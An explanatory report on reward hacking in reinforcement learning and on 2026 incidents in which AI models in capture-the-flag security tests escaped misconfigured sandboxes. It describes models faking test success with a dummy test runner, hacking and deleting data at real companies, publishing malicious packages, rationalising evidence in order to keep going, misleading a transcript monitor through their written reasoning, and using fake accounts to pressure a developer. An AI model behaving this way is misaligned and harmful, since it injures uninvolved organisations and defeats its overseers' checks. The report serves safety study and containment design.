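Suppose one attempt in eight uses an exploit and earns 1, while the other seven fail and earn 0. Subtracting the average reward gives the exploit 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, so training strongly reinforces it. Once all eight attempts use it, each gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the model stops learning from that task. The model has then learned nothing about programming from the task, even if it was allowed to cheat.

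The best response to a known exploit is therefore to close it. Llama models that Jose and Stastny trained in a repaired version of their environment did not become more misaligned. Developers should also remove attempts that used the exploit from the data they use to train other models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that even if only 1% of the examples a model imitates contain hacking, the behaviour can resurface in later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task.

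Inoculation is more useful for exploits that nobody has found yet. Yudelson and Ivanov built one environment so that no single trick would work on every task, but both of their models found one that did. The models replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always signalled success. A general permission in the prompt covers exploits like this before anyone knows about them, although it may also make the model find them sooner.

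Giving a model a good character beforehand does not seem to be a substitute for fixing the exploit. *"It's Just a Small Weapon"* (2026) describes training GPT-OSS 20b on written principles and then rewarding it for hacking in coding environments. The model still learned to hack.

Anthropic has since repeated the basic experiment with a more recent model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that Hacker-Opus's starting version never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and describes reward hacking as a plausible cause of the real incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026. It recommends attacking environments before use, monitoring models during training, and adding inoculation for any exploits that get through. Some probably will, since Anthropic also says reducing reward hacking is becoming harder.

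## The 2026 cybersecurity tests: when the boundary of a test environment fails

In 2026, Claude models taking security tests broke into the computers of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

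Players who climbed out of the planned area in Deus Ex were still inside the game, so their actions affected nothing outside it. An agent that leaves its test environment may reach systems that belong to real people, who never agreed to take part.

### A simulation with an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a piece of secret information, the "flag". Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model to learn what it can do and design safeguards to match. During the tests, it turns off the filters that block hacking in its released models, because they would hide the model's real ability. With the filters off, isolating the test environment matters more than usual.

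An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. The models' prompts described the environments as simulations without internet access but set no limits on where to look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company noticed.

A model that came across a working website could therefore conclude either that the prompt was wrong or that the website was part of the exercise. The second conclusion was reasonable at first, because these exercises often include realistic details.

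### The four incidents

The earliest incident happened in January 2026 and the other three between April and July. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What happened outside it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | It took control of a third party's machine and read one person's information | It used up its budget of text |
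| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not get the flag from its target | It took data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and deleted a user's account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model chose a plan that required publishing software | Fifteen outside systems installed its malicious package, and it entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
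| Internal research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | It broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

In three of the four cases, the model had lost its target or run out of ideas for attacking it. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit and a promise that quitting would not be penalized. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone. A working exit would have been an easy way to prevent some of the harm.

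Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

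That first search relied on an AI agent and missed some transcripts, including the one from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### Enforced, stated and inferred boundaries

Test designers can enforce a boundary, for example by blocking every connection to the internet. They can state one in the instructions by telling the agent which systems to leave alone. Or they can expect the agent to infer one, such as that a stranger's computers are not part of the exercise.

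The enforced boundary failed first. The models could reach the internet, which the task did not require. Wang and colleagues call this flaw excessive permissions in benchmarks. Anthropic's models had an open connection. Reuters reports in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that an OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet.

The designers had hardly stated a boundary. "You have no internet access" describes the environment without forbidding anything. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied when the connection turned out to be open. The description instead became false and gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fake.

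This made the inferred boundary weaker just when it was needed. Suppose one environment in 100 has an open connection by mistake, and a model in such an environment attacks a real system one time in ten (invented figures). Harm then occurs in one environment in 1,000. If a false claim in the prompt raises the model's rate to eight in ten, harm occurs in one environment in 125. The claim is harmless while the connection is closed, so testing a correctly sealed environment would not reveal the problem.

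The inferred boundary failed in all four incidents. Only the internal research model stopped because it recognised that a target was real, and by then it had already broken in.

### How the models discounted the evidence

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now sees two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete a task even when this could do harm.

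To test for bias, the researchers took the outputs Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1%.

Part of that gap may be the prompt's fault, because the fresh copies saw the outputs without the earlier context. But a false statement at the start can excuse only so much. Suppose the prompt makes a model think the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a real connection, and each independent piece of evidence is three times as likely if the connection is real (invented figures). After seven pieces, the odds are

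3⁷ : 1,000 = 2,187 : 1,000

or about two to one in favour of a real connection. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing its package, this time with clearer evidence that its target might be real. In 88% of these replays the model said that the target might be real, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the clearer evidence, so what it said about its surroundings did not seem to determine what it did. When the output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never used its original route to publish the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

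Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It said that the company was real, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The researchers replayed this run with different additions:

| Added to the run | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

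A stated boundary would therefore probably have stopped Opus 4.7. It might have worked less well on Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it which systems were in scope just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model was already pursuing its plan when it got these reminders, and a rule given at the start might have kept it from choosing that plan. Still, a designer cannot assume that a model will keep following one sentence at the top of a prompt through 30 hours of work.

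The internal research model looked best in July because it had stopped by itself. But when researchers replayed up to ten actions from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions (0.945¹² ≈ 0.51). If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

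Training may have encouraged models to assume that they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments imitate websites and applications, so a model that assumes they are simulated is usually right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this assumption as an excuse for reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's card. The rate fell during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded the excuse consistently. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

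### No attempt to hide it

Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that Claude tried to conceal what it had done. In each case, one copy of a model was working on its assigned exercise, with no other goal and no help from other agents. Anthropic has examined the January incident in less depth than the others. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which can see the transcripts and interview staff.

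Mythos 5 may not have been fully open. When the researchers paused the run and asked about real-world harm, the model admitted the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they described the answer as a private note. Tools for examining the model's internal state also gave weak evidence that it had doubts it did not write down.

An agent can mislead a monitor without hiding anything. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

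### Meta and Google

On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that one of the company's models had hacked another company during a security test. The spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the firm that had built Anthropic's environments (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

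Google confirmed in September that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models took no information. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* criticises Google for keeping quiet for months. Since all three developers used Irregular, these cases should not count as three independent failures of containment.

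### Bad containment or bad behaviour?

Some people outside Anthropic focus mainly on the enforced boundary. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, had described OpenAI's breach as more about containment than about an attacker, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's July report. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter to Meta that calls misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

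Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but argues that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute supports that argument. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's finding about concealment does not cover this incident, which involved deceiving someone.

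### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its security tests and set new rules for itself and its partners, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes. The new rules strengthen all three kinds of boundary.

Testers now have to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also confirm that the task can be solved and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. In the prompt, they must state what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. In Anthropic's own tests, a monitor blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

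To improve what models infer, Anthropic is adding training tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and that reward the model only for stopping. It had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but released a model trained without them. Employees found that model more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on more of these tasks. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

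Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the incidents. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary environment.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can detect tests. Anthropic's simulation cannot settle this, because the two newer models did serious harm only after their output had correctly described the environment as simulated.
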